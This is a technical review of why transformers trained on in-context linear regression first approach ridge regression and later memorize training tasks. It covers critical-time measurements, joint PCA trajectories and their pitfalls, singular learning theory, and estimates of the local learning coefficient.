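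Forgetting stops at 2,048 tasks in these runs, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that more data moved the same kind of transformer away from ridge with up to $2^{14}$ tasks. The two results are compatible because Panwar and colleagues looked for a visible rise in the loss within a single run, while Raventós and colleagues compared the final predictions of runs with up to four times as much data. Their comparison could detect departures from ridge too small or too late to show in the loss curves.

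Panwar and colleagues also checked whether forgetting depended on details of the set-up:

- **Model size.** They varied the number of layers and the embedding size for every power of two from 16 to 2,048 tasks, and all the transformers showed forgetting. With 256 or more tasks, larger transformers forgot more. With fewer tasks, size had no clear effect.
- **Learning rate.** At $M = 128$, they tried several learning rates, each with and without a schedule that changes the rate during training. The course and extent of forgetting varied, but it occurred every time.
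- **Position encodings.** These are signals that tell a transformer where each element stands in the sequence. The evidence here is indirect, because it comes from the experiments with other function families, in which a 12-layer transformer without position encodings also showed forgetting.
- **Dimension.** They compared tasks in 3, 8 and 16 dimensions at $M = 128$, with the signal-to-noise ratio held constant. The more dimensions the tasks had, the further the transformer's loss on new tasks ended up from that of ridge.

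The learning-rate check matters most for interpreting the earlier results because it rules out learning-rate decay as the cause of the departure from ridge. Both groups normally let the learning rate fall to zero, but the departure also occurs without a schedule.

### Critical times in a two-layer transformer

Carroll and colleagues made the most detailed study of single runs, using the two-layer transformer from their threshold experiment. It has 2.65 million parameters and trains for 150,000 steps without weight decay. They trained it with 23 finite values of $M$, from 1 to 32,768, and once with a new task in every sequence ($M = \infty$). The task sets are nested, and they call the one task that belongs to all of them the root task.

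Each run produced 2,203 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular steps. About 1,500 are 100 steps apart, and the rest are spaced logarithmically to capture the rapid changes early in training. The out-of-distribution loss was measured at every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences. The critical time was read from the loss curves after light smoothing.

| Training tasks ($M$) | Critical time (steps) | Course of the out-of-distribution loss |
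|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | Lowest almost at the start |
| 8 | 1,860 | Dips slightly, then rises |
| 16 | 2,570 | Falls towards ridge, then rises to dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | Falls towards ridge, then rises to dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | Falls towards ridge, then rises to dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | Falls towards ridge, then rises to dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | Falls towards ridge, then rises part of the way |
| 724 | 39,900 | Falls to ridge and stays there |
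| 1,024 | 145,300 | Falls to ridge and stays there |
| $\infty$ | 150,000 | Falls to ridge and stays there |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the transformer first moves towards ridge and then all the way to dMMSE. With 182 or 256 tasks, it moves away from ridge but does not reach dMMSE by the end of the run. With 362 or more, it stays close to ridge once it gets there. The critical time has little meaning for these larger values, because the loss hardly changes after the transformer reaches ridge, and small fluctuations can determine when the loss is lowest.

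The critical time rises with $M$ over the whole range in which transformers move away from ridge regression, but unevenly. It changes little between 16 and 46 tasks, then nearly triples by 64. The critical times vary less when measured in repetitions of each task. With 1,024 sequences per step, each task has appeared about 164,000 times by the critical time when $M = 16$, and about 119,000 times when $M = 256$. The lowest figure in this range is about 73,000, at $M = 46$. Under the $M^{0.47}$ fit, by contrast, the number of repetitions at the critical time would fall steadily as $M$ grows.

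The step counts also depend on the learning rate, which rises over the first 50,000 steps. Every turn away from ridge listed in the table begins during this rise. The learning rate is about 5% of its final value at step 2,570 and about 59% at step 29,700. A different schedule would probably shift the critical times, especially the early ones.

The three smaller versions of this transformer, which have embeddings of 128 or 256 numbers and, in one case, a single attention head, also showed transient ridge. In each, the critical time increased with $M$ over the values of $M$ for which the transformer still moved away from ridge regression.

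### Joint trajectory analysis

The out-of-distribution loss measures a transformer's performance only on new tasks. A transformer could get worse on those while its predictions on training tasks moved steadily towards dMMSE. To see what happens on training tasks, Carroll and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to compare the predictions of all their transformers on sequences from the root task. The first principal component is the direction in which a set of points varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to those before it.

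The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw 512 sequences from the root task and keep them fixed. A transformer makes 16 predictions on each, so its behaviour on this set is a list of $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ numbers, or a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions.
2. Compute this list for every checkpoint of every run. Stack the lists as the rows of one matrix $F$, which has about 53,000 rows (24 runs with 2,203 checkpoints each).
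3. Subtract the mean of each column and factor the result as $F = U \Lambda V^\top$, the singular value decomposition. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, in order of the variance they explain.
4. Multiply each row of $F$ by the first two columns of $V$. This gives every checkpoint two coordinates, and joining the checkpoints of one run in order draws its path across a plane.
5. Compute the predictions of ridge, and of dMMSE for each $M$, on the same 512 sequences. Project them into the same plane as fixed points.

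The analysis is joint because all the runs share one set of axes. With a separate PCA for each run, the axes would differ and the paths would not be comparable. The predictions of dMMSE and ridge enter only in the last step, so they do not affect the choice of axes. If an axis separates them, the transformers' own behaviour must vary along it.

The first component follows the loss on the root task, and Carroll and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how far training has progressed. The second component roughly separates ridge from dMMSE and also correlates with the out-of-distribution loss.

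In this plane, transformers trained on few tasks move directly to dMMSE. As $M$ increases, the paths bend increasingly towards ridge before turning to dMMSE, so these transformers approach ridge and then leave it on a training task as well as on new ones. Above the threshold, transformers go directly to ridge and stay there. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the ridge solution influences training even when the transformer does not end there, and they attribute this influence to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity.

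The predictions at positions 3 to 5, where the transformer has seen two to four examples, contribute most to the second component, as measured by the average size of the weights for each position in the corresponding column of $V$. This fits the fact that the two predictors differ most on training tasks when the context is short.

The first position contributes less, probably because dMMSE and ridge give nearly the same prediction there unless $M$ is small. At that position, dMMSE uses the average of the training tasks, which has a typical length of about $\sqrt{D/M}$. For 64 tasks in 8 dimensions this is 0.35, so the average is close to the zero vector that ridge uses. The first two positions contribute strongly to the third component, and later positions dominate the fourth. A plot of the second component against the fourth shows an especially sharp turn away from ridge at $M = 128$.

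### Pitfalls of the trajectory plots

The first two components explain only 27.5% of the variance, so two checkpoints that look close in the plane may be far apart in the full space. Carroll and colleagues also measured the distances from ridge and dMMSE using all 8,192 predictions. They used these distances to determine which transformers approximate ridge at their critical time and which approximate dMMSE at the end of training.

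The paths also depend on which checkpoints are included. PCA weights every checkpoint equally, so periods with more checkpoints have more influence on the axes. Using only the logarithmically spaced checkpoints gives paths much like those from the full set, but using only the evenly spaced ones, most of which come from late in training, gives fairly different paths. The number of sequences matters less, and 16 sequences give results similar to those from 512.

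A more serious problem is that PCA can produce turning points from data that contain none. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. They proved that, for a long walk of $n$ steps in a space with many more than $n$ dimensions, the coordinate on component $j$ at step $t$ is proportional to

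$$\frac{1}{j} \cos\left( \frac{\pi j t}{n} \right).$$

The first coordinate thus moves steadily from one extreme to the other. The second falls from its maximum to its minimum at the halfway point, then rises back to its maximum. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, a plot of the second against the first is a parabola. It looks like the path of a system that moves towards one point and then turns towards another, even though every step was random.

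In PCA of a random walk, component $j$ explains $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the variance, which is about 61% for the first and 15% for the second. A random walk can therefore also make it look as if a few directions account for most of the movement. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of real networks during training, including a large image classifier, the distribution of variances resembled that of a random walk with a steady drift.

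The same problem arises with data other than random walks. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that merely change smoothly over time. Very different data sets can therefore yield similar components, so the shape of a component reveals little about its cause. A transformer's predictions also change fairly smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, so the same concern applies to them.

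A turning point in such a plot may still be meaningful. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, an online post about PCA of random walks, argues that when a system develops in stages, the first component tends to track how far that development has progressed. The second component then turns at the midpoint of development, which can be far from the midpoint in training steps. The commenter reports seeing this in a few systems but has only a partial proof. If the argument is right, it would explain why a turn marks a change of stage, but other evidence would be needed to show that the earlier stage is ridge regression.

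Carroll and colleagues raise the random-walk problem themselves. They say that turning points in these plots need independent support, and they treat theirs as meaningful only because the second component turns at the same training steps at which the out-of-distribution loss is lowest. This is a strong check because the loss does not depend on PCA and is measured on different sequences, with tasks that the transformers never saw in training. The random-walk result also does not explain why the bend towards ridge is absent at small $M$, grows as $M$ approaches the threshold, and ends at ridge above it.

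## The Bayesian theory of a trade-off between loss and complexity

An explanation of transient ridge has to account for why the transformer first approaches a solution with a higher training loss than dMMSE, and why it later leaves. Carroll and colleagues propose that the course of training depends on each solution's loss and complexity, and that loss matters more as training goes on. Ridge would then come first because it is simpler, and dMMSE would replace it because it is more accurate. They take this trade-off from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian inference in models where many different parameter values give the same predictions, such as neural networks.

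### A posterior over weights

Both dMMSE and ridge apply Bayes' theorem to task vectors, given the examples in one context. Singular learning theory applies it to the weights $w$ of the whole network, given $n$ training samples. It starts from a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over weights. Let $\ell_n(w)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of a sample, which serves as the loss. The likelihood of all the data is then $\exp(-n\ell_n(w))$, and the posterior probability of a region $U$ of the weight space $W$ is

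$$p_n(U) = \frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n(W)}, \qquad Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)} \varphi(w)\, dw .$$

The free energy of the region is $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$, so a region with low free energy has high posterior mass.

Because $Z_n(U)$ is an integral, it depends on volume as well as loss. A single weight vector has no volume, so it contributes nothing by itself, however low its loss. A region can have a large integral because its best weights have a very low loss, or because a large volume of its weights have a fairly low one. Volume matters most when $n$ is small, because the factor $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$ is then nearly the same for a good solution and a slightly better one, but even a small difference in loss becomes decisive when $n$ is large.

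Low-loss volume is large where many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Levine (2026) gives a simple cause in *Math for AI Safety*. When a layer gives zero weight to one of its inputs, the earlier weights that produce that input can take any values without affecting the output. Minima where weights can vary freely in this way are called degenerate.

### The local learning coefficient

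The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the standard for "low" becomes stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a local minimum $w^*$ of the expected loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ tends to zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} (-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

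for some constant $c$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. In many cases $m = 1$ and the logarithm drops out.

Two loss functions of two weights show how regular and degenerate minima differ. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has a regular minimum at the origin. It is below $\epsilon$ on a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so the LLC is 1. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ has a degenerate minimum there. It is zero along both axes, and its low-loss region is a cross-shaped band around them. Within the square from −1 to 1, this band has an area of about $8\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the LLC at the origin is 1/4. For $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the disc covers less than 0.01% of the square and the band covers 19%. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 16 also divides the disc's area by 16, but only roughly halves the band's.

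Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of information. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as accurate. At a regular minimum with $d$ parameters, the LLC is $d/2$, and degenerate directions reduce it, so twice the LLC is an effective parameter count. The LLC also depends on the data through the loss, so the same weights can have different LLCs on training sets with different numbers of tasks.

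### Watanabe's expansion

The LLC enters the free energy through the same volume. Taking the factor $e^{-n\ell(w^*)}$ out of the integral leaves weights whose excess loss is well below $1/n$ with a factor near 1, and those far above it with a factor near 0. What remains is roughly the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. The negative logarithm then gives Watanabe's expansion:

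$$F_n(U) = n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The last term is a remainder that stays bounded, with high probability, as $n$ grows. For large $n$, the free energy is therefore approximately $n$ times the loss, plus the LLC times $\log n$.

The rough argument ignores the difference between the loss on a sample and the expected loss, which Watanabe's proof handles under several conditions:

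- The loss must be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point.
- The log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any others nearby must have a variance no larger than a constant times its mean.
- In the basic theorem, as Levine states it, some setting of the weights must reproduce the true distribution exactly.
- For a region around one solution, that solution must have the lowest loss in the region and be at least as degenerate as any other point with that loss.

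Carroll and colleagues assume that such conditions hold for their transformers. The first condition fails for some networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero.

### When the posterior changes sides

Let $u$ be weights that implement ridge and $v$ weights that implement dMMSE, each with a surrounding region, $U$ and $V$. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of ridge. If the lower-order terms cancel,

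$$\log \frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx \Delta\lambda \log n - g\,n ,$$

where $g = \ell(u) - \ell(v)$ is the extra loss of ridge and $\Delta\lambda = \lambda(v) - \lambda(u)$ is the extra complexity of dMMSE. If both are positive, the first term favours ridge and the second favours dMMSE. The linear term eventually outgrows the logarithm, and the posterior changes sides where

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{g} .$$

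This movement of posterior mass between regions as $n$ grows is called internal model selection.

If the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 50, the right-hand side is 5,000, so $n$ is about 54,500.

| Samples ($n$) | $50 \log n$ | $0.01\,n$ | Log-odds for ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 10 | 335 |
| 5,000 | 426 | 50 | 376 |
| 20,000 | 495 | 200 | 295 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 1,000 | −424 |

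The log-odds for ridge rise until $n = \Delta\lambda/g = 5{,}000$ and then fall. Halving the loss gap to 0.005 moves the switch to about 117,000 samples, which is slightly more than double because $\log n$ also grows.

The posterior switches abruptly near $n = 54{,}500$, where the log-odds fall by about 0.009 per sample. The odds go from 150 to 1 for ridge to 150 to 1 against it within roughly 1,100 samples, or 2% of the total. Real transformers leave ridge much more slowly. With 256 tasks, the two-layer transformer has still not reached dMMSE about 120,000 steps after it begins to leave ridge. A training run has to pass through the weights between the two solutions, while a posterior can move its mass from one region to another without doing so.

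### Predictions for low, intermediate and high task diversity

Carroll and colleagues use the formula to predict how the course of training depends on $M$. They assume that as $M$ grows, the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE shrinks and the LLC of dMMSE rises.

The first assumption is well founded because the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate as $M$ grows. The second is an expectation, since no theorem gives the LLC of a transformer that implements dMMSE. A network that stores more task vectors should need more precisely set weights. The ridge formula does not involve the training tasks, so the complexity of a transformer that implements it should depend much less on $M$.

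| Task diversity | Loss of dMMSE compared with ridge | LLC of dMMSE compared with ridge | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower | Lower | Straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | Towards ridge, then to dMMSE |
| High | Slightly lower | Much higher | To ridge, with no departure before training ends |

At low $M$, dMMSE has both lower loss and lower complexity, so the posterior never favours ridge. At intermediate $M$, the posterior switches from ridge to dMMSE at a sample size that increases with $M$, because the LLC gap grows and the loss gap shrinks, both of which raise the ratio $\Delta\lambda/g$. At high $M$, training ends before the switch would occur. Taken literally, the formula implies that the posterior eventually favours dMMSE however many tasks there are. Carroll and colleagues expect gradual changes between the three ranges.

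These predictions broadly match the experiments, including the later critical times at larger $M$. They also combine the two partial explanations from the earlier debate, simplicity and accuracy. But transient ridge was already known when Carroll and colleagues applied the theory to it, so the match is weaker evidence than if the theory had predicted it in advance. A more independent test is to measure whether the LLC of trained transformers rises with $M$ and overtakes that of ridge.

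### The neglected terms

The expansion is an approximation for large $n$, and the derivation of the switching point keeps only its first two terms. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) points out that the constant terms and the terms of order $n$, $\log n$ and $\log\log n$ can all compete in the free energy.

A small autoencoder shows how much the constants can matter. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. The network represents inputs as arrows in the plane, and in many of its solutions the arrows form a regular polygon. In the pentagon solution, five inputs have arrows and the network ignores the sixth, while in the hexagon solution all six have arrows. The extra arrow fixes three more parameters, which raises the LLC by 3/2.

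| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

For this network, Chen and colleagues could calculate both quantities exactly. They estimated the difference between the constants from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, weights of length $\lVert w \rVert$ carry a penalty of $\lVert w \rVert^2/2$, which is 2.75 larger for the hexagon than for the pentagon. With this estimate, the equation predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 samples. When they sampled from the posterior at different values of $n$, with ten data sets for each, the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 samples.

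This is good evidence that the theory describes Bayesian inference in a small network. But the result depends on the constant, because without it the same equation puts the switch at about 445 samples, well before the observed one.

Nobody has calculated the constants for the regression transformers. Carroll and colleagues assume that they cancel but acknowledge that they may not, especially at low $n$. Suppose that, in the example with a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 50, the squared length of the weight vector is 200 larger for dMMSE than for ridge. With the same prior, this adds 100 to the log-odds for ridge and delays the switch from 54,500 to about 65,400 samples. The order of the two solutions stays the same, but predicting exactly when the switch happens would require the constants.

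### Training steps and sample size

In the Bayesian theory, $n$ is the size of the data set, and the posterior takes full account of all $n$ samples. Carroll and colleagues use training time in place of $n$. Their transformers receive new sequences at every step, so the number of sequences seen grows in proportion to the number of steps. Raventós and colleagues found that the total number of sequences matters more than how they are divided into batches, which also suggests that sample count is a reasonable measure of training progress.

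The two quantities are still different. A training step moves the weights a short distance that depends on the learning rate, which has no counterpart in the posterior. A network can also change solutions when the data set does not grow. The autoencoders of Chen and colleagues passed through several polygons during training on a fixed set of 1,000 samples, for which there is only one posterior.

Using the literal number of training sequences as the sample size would also give implausible transition times. If the model treats the noise as Gaussian with its true variance, dividing squared error by $2\sigma^2$ converts it to negative log-likelihood. In the two-layer experiment, $2\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and each sequence has 16 predictions, so a gap of 0.01 in mean squared error becomes a gap of 0.64 in negative log-likelihood per sequence. With an LLC gap of 50, the posterior would shift from the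 simpler solution to the one with lower loss after about 480 sequences, less than half of the first batch.

The transformer with $M = 16$ starts to move away from the ridge solution after about 2.6 million sequences. With the same loss gap, the formula would put the switch there only if the LLC gap were more than 100,000. The theory may therefore explain the order in which the solutions appear and the direction in which the critical time moves, but it does not predict the critical time in steps. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance.

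### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Bayesian inference covers all possible weights at once, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows one path through weight space, using a noisy estimate of the slope from each batch, and can get stuck. Chen and colleagues compared the two in the autoencoder. They started one set of SGD runs near a four-sided solution and another set of 400 from weights sampled from the posterior at $n = 100$. Every run trained on 1,000 samples.

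The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the polygon solutions that dominate the posterior. The estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. SGD thus moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when $n$ grows.

However, SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, even with 1,000 samples. The posterior makes this switch near 600 samples, and at 1,000 most of its mass lies around the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high barrier or a large distance may separate the two regions, or that SGD makes this move only rarely.

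They therefore propose that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The reverse need not hold. Their calculations support a Bayesian counterpart for most of the transitions they observed in SGD, but were inconclusive for two at very small $n$. For regression, the hypothesis would imply that if a transformer leaves ridge during training, the posterior also leaves it at some sample size, but not that the transformer leaves ridge whenever the posterior does.

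Later work casts doubt on the general claim that training a network samples from the posterior. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the claim is probably false for real networks. Even gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, which in theory does sample from the posterior, would need unrealistically long to do so. Ordinary SGD also produces a distribution over weights that is not Bayesian at small scales. Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum lowered its estimated LLC, although none of these optimizer settings appears in the posterior.

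A weaker claim is that SGD follows a distorted version of the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which SGD can reach some regions more easily than others. In their model, regions with a low LLC slow the spread of SGD, which would help explain why a transformer lingers near a simple solution. They trained many copies of a small network on a toy classification problem and compared where SGD ended up with an approximate posterior. SGD favoured one group of solutions more than the posterior did, but the two distributions almost matched after they corrected for how easily SGD can reach each region. The correction includes a length scale that they tuned to the SGD results, so some of the agreement comes from fitting. The model also assumes that SGD has roughly settled into a steady state, which is not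 true of a transformer that is still moving from ridge to dMMSE.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate. The weights start at a point of zero loss and can then drift to other such points. In the earlier example $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the LLC is 1/2 along the line $w_1 = 0$, away from the origin, and 1/4 along the line $w_2 = 0$. Larsson's calculation for functions of this type indicates that weights starting on the first line drift to the origin and then stay on the second line, which is more degenerate.

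Larsson derives the candidate limit but does not prove that the process converges to it, and real SGD noise is not equally strong in all directions. A more basic limitation for transient ridge is that the result concerns solutions with equal loss, while ridge and dMMSE have different losses. The result supports the idea that noise pushes a network towards a low LLC, but it does not show when a lower loss outweighs that push.

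Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the role of the LLC by intervening in training. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms classify the training data perfectly: one checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the LLC of each algorithm, then reweighted the data to make one algorithm more complex relative to the other. After retraining, the proportion of transformers that learned each algorithm shifted as predicted. An intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but reweighting the data also changes the gradients directly, so the LLC may not be the only cause. Wang and Murfet describe the link between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

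Attempts to predict the timing of a transition have had less success. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to change solutions. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 went from memorizing to generalizing (grokking). Among these, the change in free energy was related to the waiting time in the expected direction but explained little of its variation. In 60 toy autoencoders, the direction of the relation depended on the method used to detect transitions.

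Predictions of the sample size at which a transition occurs have been more successful. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated the posterior for a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous element of a sequence. Their theory, which does not use the LLC, predicts that at about 300 training examples the layer suddenly switches from attending to all elements equally to attending to the previous one. They confirmed the switch both by sampling from the posterior and by training with Adam, a widely used variant of SGD. They varied the size of the training set from one network to the next, so the experiment supports a match between the posterior and fully trained networks but does not test whether a single network makes the same switch during training.

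Applying the LLC to a solution that training later abandons is also a problem, because the definition requires a local minimum. If a transformer can leave ridge by going steadily downhill, ridge is something like a saddle of its training loss rather than a local minimum. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the set of weights with loss at most $\epsilon$ above the saddle's does not shrink to a point or a thin band, because it includes everything on the downhill side. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement for the LLC at saddles as an open problem, even for networks made only of linear layers.

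## Measurements of complexity in the trained transformers

The Bayesian explanation of transient ridge assumes that the LLC of a transformer implementing dMMSE rises with $M$ and, at intermediate $M$, exceeds the LLC of one implementing ridge. Carroll and colleagues tested this by estimating the LLC of their transformers. They could not calculate it exactly because the only known exact method, an algebraic procedure called resolution of singularities, is intractable for most networks (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*).

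### Sampling nearby weights

The LLC describes how fast low-loss volume shrinks, but nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with 2.65 million dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near a checkpoint $w^*$, with a preference for low loss, and measure how far the loss rises on average. The samples come from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left( -n\beta\, \ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert w - w^* \rVert^2 \right).$$

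This is a Bayesian posterior with two changes. The factor $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, rescales the sample size, so $n\beta$ acts as an effective number of samples. The second term works like a spring of strength $\gamma$ that holds the samples close to $w^*$. The estimate of the LLC is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}_w\big( \ell_n(w) \big) - \ell_n(w^*) \right).$$

A short calculation shows why this works at a minimum with multiplicity 1. The volume of weights with excess loss below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, so the density of weights at excess loss $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Sampling multiplies this density by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. Leaving the spring aside, the average excess loss is then

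$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda} e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\, d\epsilon}{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda-1} e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\, d\epsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

The LLC at a quadratic minimum does not depend on how steep the minimum is. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) illustrates this with the loss $aw_1^2 + bw_2^2 + cw_3^2$, whose LLC at the origin is 3/2 for any positive $a$, $b$ and $c$. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance would add 1/4 to the LLC instead of 1/2.

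To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. A chain starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2} \Big( n\beta\, \nabla \ell_m(w_t) + \gamma (w_t - w^*) \Big) + \xi_t ,$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ sequences, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\eta$ in every coordinate. The noise pushes the weights away from the checkpoint, the gradient pushes them towards low loss, and the spring pulls them back to $w^*$. After a burn-in period, whose samples are thrown away, the average loss along the chain replaces the expectation in the formula.

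Carroll and colleagues used the following settings for every transformer and checkpoint.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Independent chains | 8 |
| Burn-in steps per chain | 2,500 |
| Draws per chain after burn-in | 1,500 |
| Effective sample size ($n\beta$) | 30 |
| Step size ($\eta$) | 0.00005 |
| Spring strength ($\gamma$) | 0.01 |
| Batch size ($m$) | 1,024 |

The value of $n\beta$ is low. The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is $n/\log n$, which would be about 148 even if $n$ were only the size of one batch. Hoogland and colleagues explain that practitioners go lower because a large $n\beta$ requires a small step size, and the chains must then be much longer to explore the surroundings of the checkpoint.

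Sampling at $n\beta = 30$ loses detail. Every 30 points of estimated LLC correspond to an average rise of 1 in the loss, which is eight times the noise variance in these experiments, whereas the LLC is defined in terms of rises that tend to zero. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, compare the inverse temperature to a dial that sets how finely the sampler resolves the loss landscape. They prove, under assumptions about the network's gradients, that the estimates are insensitive to weak patterns in the data and so describe a simplified version of the data distribution. Their theorem is about models of token sequences, and nobody has extended it to regression.

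### Accuracy and convergence

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices. These are the most realistic networks for which exact learning coefficients are known. The estimates were close to the exact values for networks with up to 100 million parameters, both at exact minima and at weights found by ordinary training. More realistic networks, such as transformers, have no known exact values to check the estimates against, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks measured under the same conditions. The order of the regression transformers' LLCs is therefore more informative than their values.

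No theorem guarantees that SGLD works here. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, the existing convergence theorems assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and this assumption fails even for linear networks with more than one layer. It is still not known why SGLD gives good local estimates anyway. Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared five samplers on deep linear networks and found that the best was a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight's recent gradients. Carroll and colleagues used plain SGLD. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* also criticizes the spring term as ad hoc and the chains for needing many passes over the data before they settle.

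Lau and colleagues describe several ways in which the estimate can go wrong:

- If the steps are too small or the chain too short, the loss is still climbing when measurement begins, and the estimate is too low.
- If the steps are too large, the chain becomes numerically unstable, and the estimate is too high or diverges.
- If the spring is too weak, the chain can escape to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative.
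- If the spring is too strong, it drowns out the gradient, and the estimate no longer reflects the loss landscape.

To choose the step size $\eta$ and $n\beta$, Carroll and colleagues tried many combinations on a few runs and checkpoints. They looked for a range in which the estimate hardly depended on the step size, then chose the largest $n\beta$ in that range and the largest step size that went with it.

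The spring is very weak in these settings. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a weight that does not affect the loss could drift about 10 units from its starting value, but 4,000 steps of noise move it only about 0.45 units. In flat directions, the length of the chain therefore limits the sampler more than the spring does.

Carroll and colleagues checked 25 checkpoints for convergence with the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the average of the first 10% of a chain after burn-in with that of the last 50%, relative to the statistical uncertainty. Values between −2 and 2 are usually acceptable, but most chains fell well outside this range. Carroll and colleagues disregarded these failures because the diagnostic reacts to tiny trends when the samples lie close together. Instead, they expressed the difference between the two averages as a percentage of the overall average. It was below 1% for 16 checkpoints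 and below 2% for 22.

The remaining exceptions, which matter more, are the chains for transformers with few tasks, which had visibly not converged at the end of training. An unconverged chain tends to underestimate the LLC, and the theory predicts a low LLC at small $M$. Some of the measured rise with $M$ could therefore come from the sampler.

### Loss and complexity at the end of training

dMMSE and ridge have no LLC of their own. They are functions, while the LLC belongs to a particular set of weights in a particular architecture. Carroll and colleagues therefore used fully trained transformers as stand-ins. Transformers trained on few tasks represent dMMSE, and the transformer that received a new task in every sequence ($M = \infty$) represents ridge.

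As the theory requires, the gap in loss between dMMSE and ridge on sequences from the training tasks shrinks as $M$ grows, and each trained transformer's loss is close to that of the predictor it serves as a proxy for.

The LLC estimates mostly agree with the theory too. Among transformers that end up at dMMSE, the LLC is below that of ridge at small $M$, but it rises with $M$ and exceeds the ridge value around the task diversities at which transient ridge first appears. At large $M$, the estimates converge to that of the $M = \infty$ transformer. The three smaller architectures gave qualitatively similar results.

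The strongest part of this evidence is where the LLCs cross, because the theory predicts transient ridge only where dMMSE has the higher LLC. An overall rise in the LLC with $M$ would be weaker support, because almost any measure of complexity might increase when a network has more tasks to store.

### The plateau above 32 tasks

Contrary to expectation, the LLC of the memorizing transformers stops rising above $M = 32$. Transformers that store 32 tasks have about the same estimated complexity as those that store 128. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the transformers may not fully approximate dMMSE at these values of $M$.

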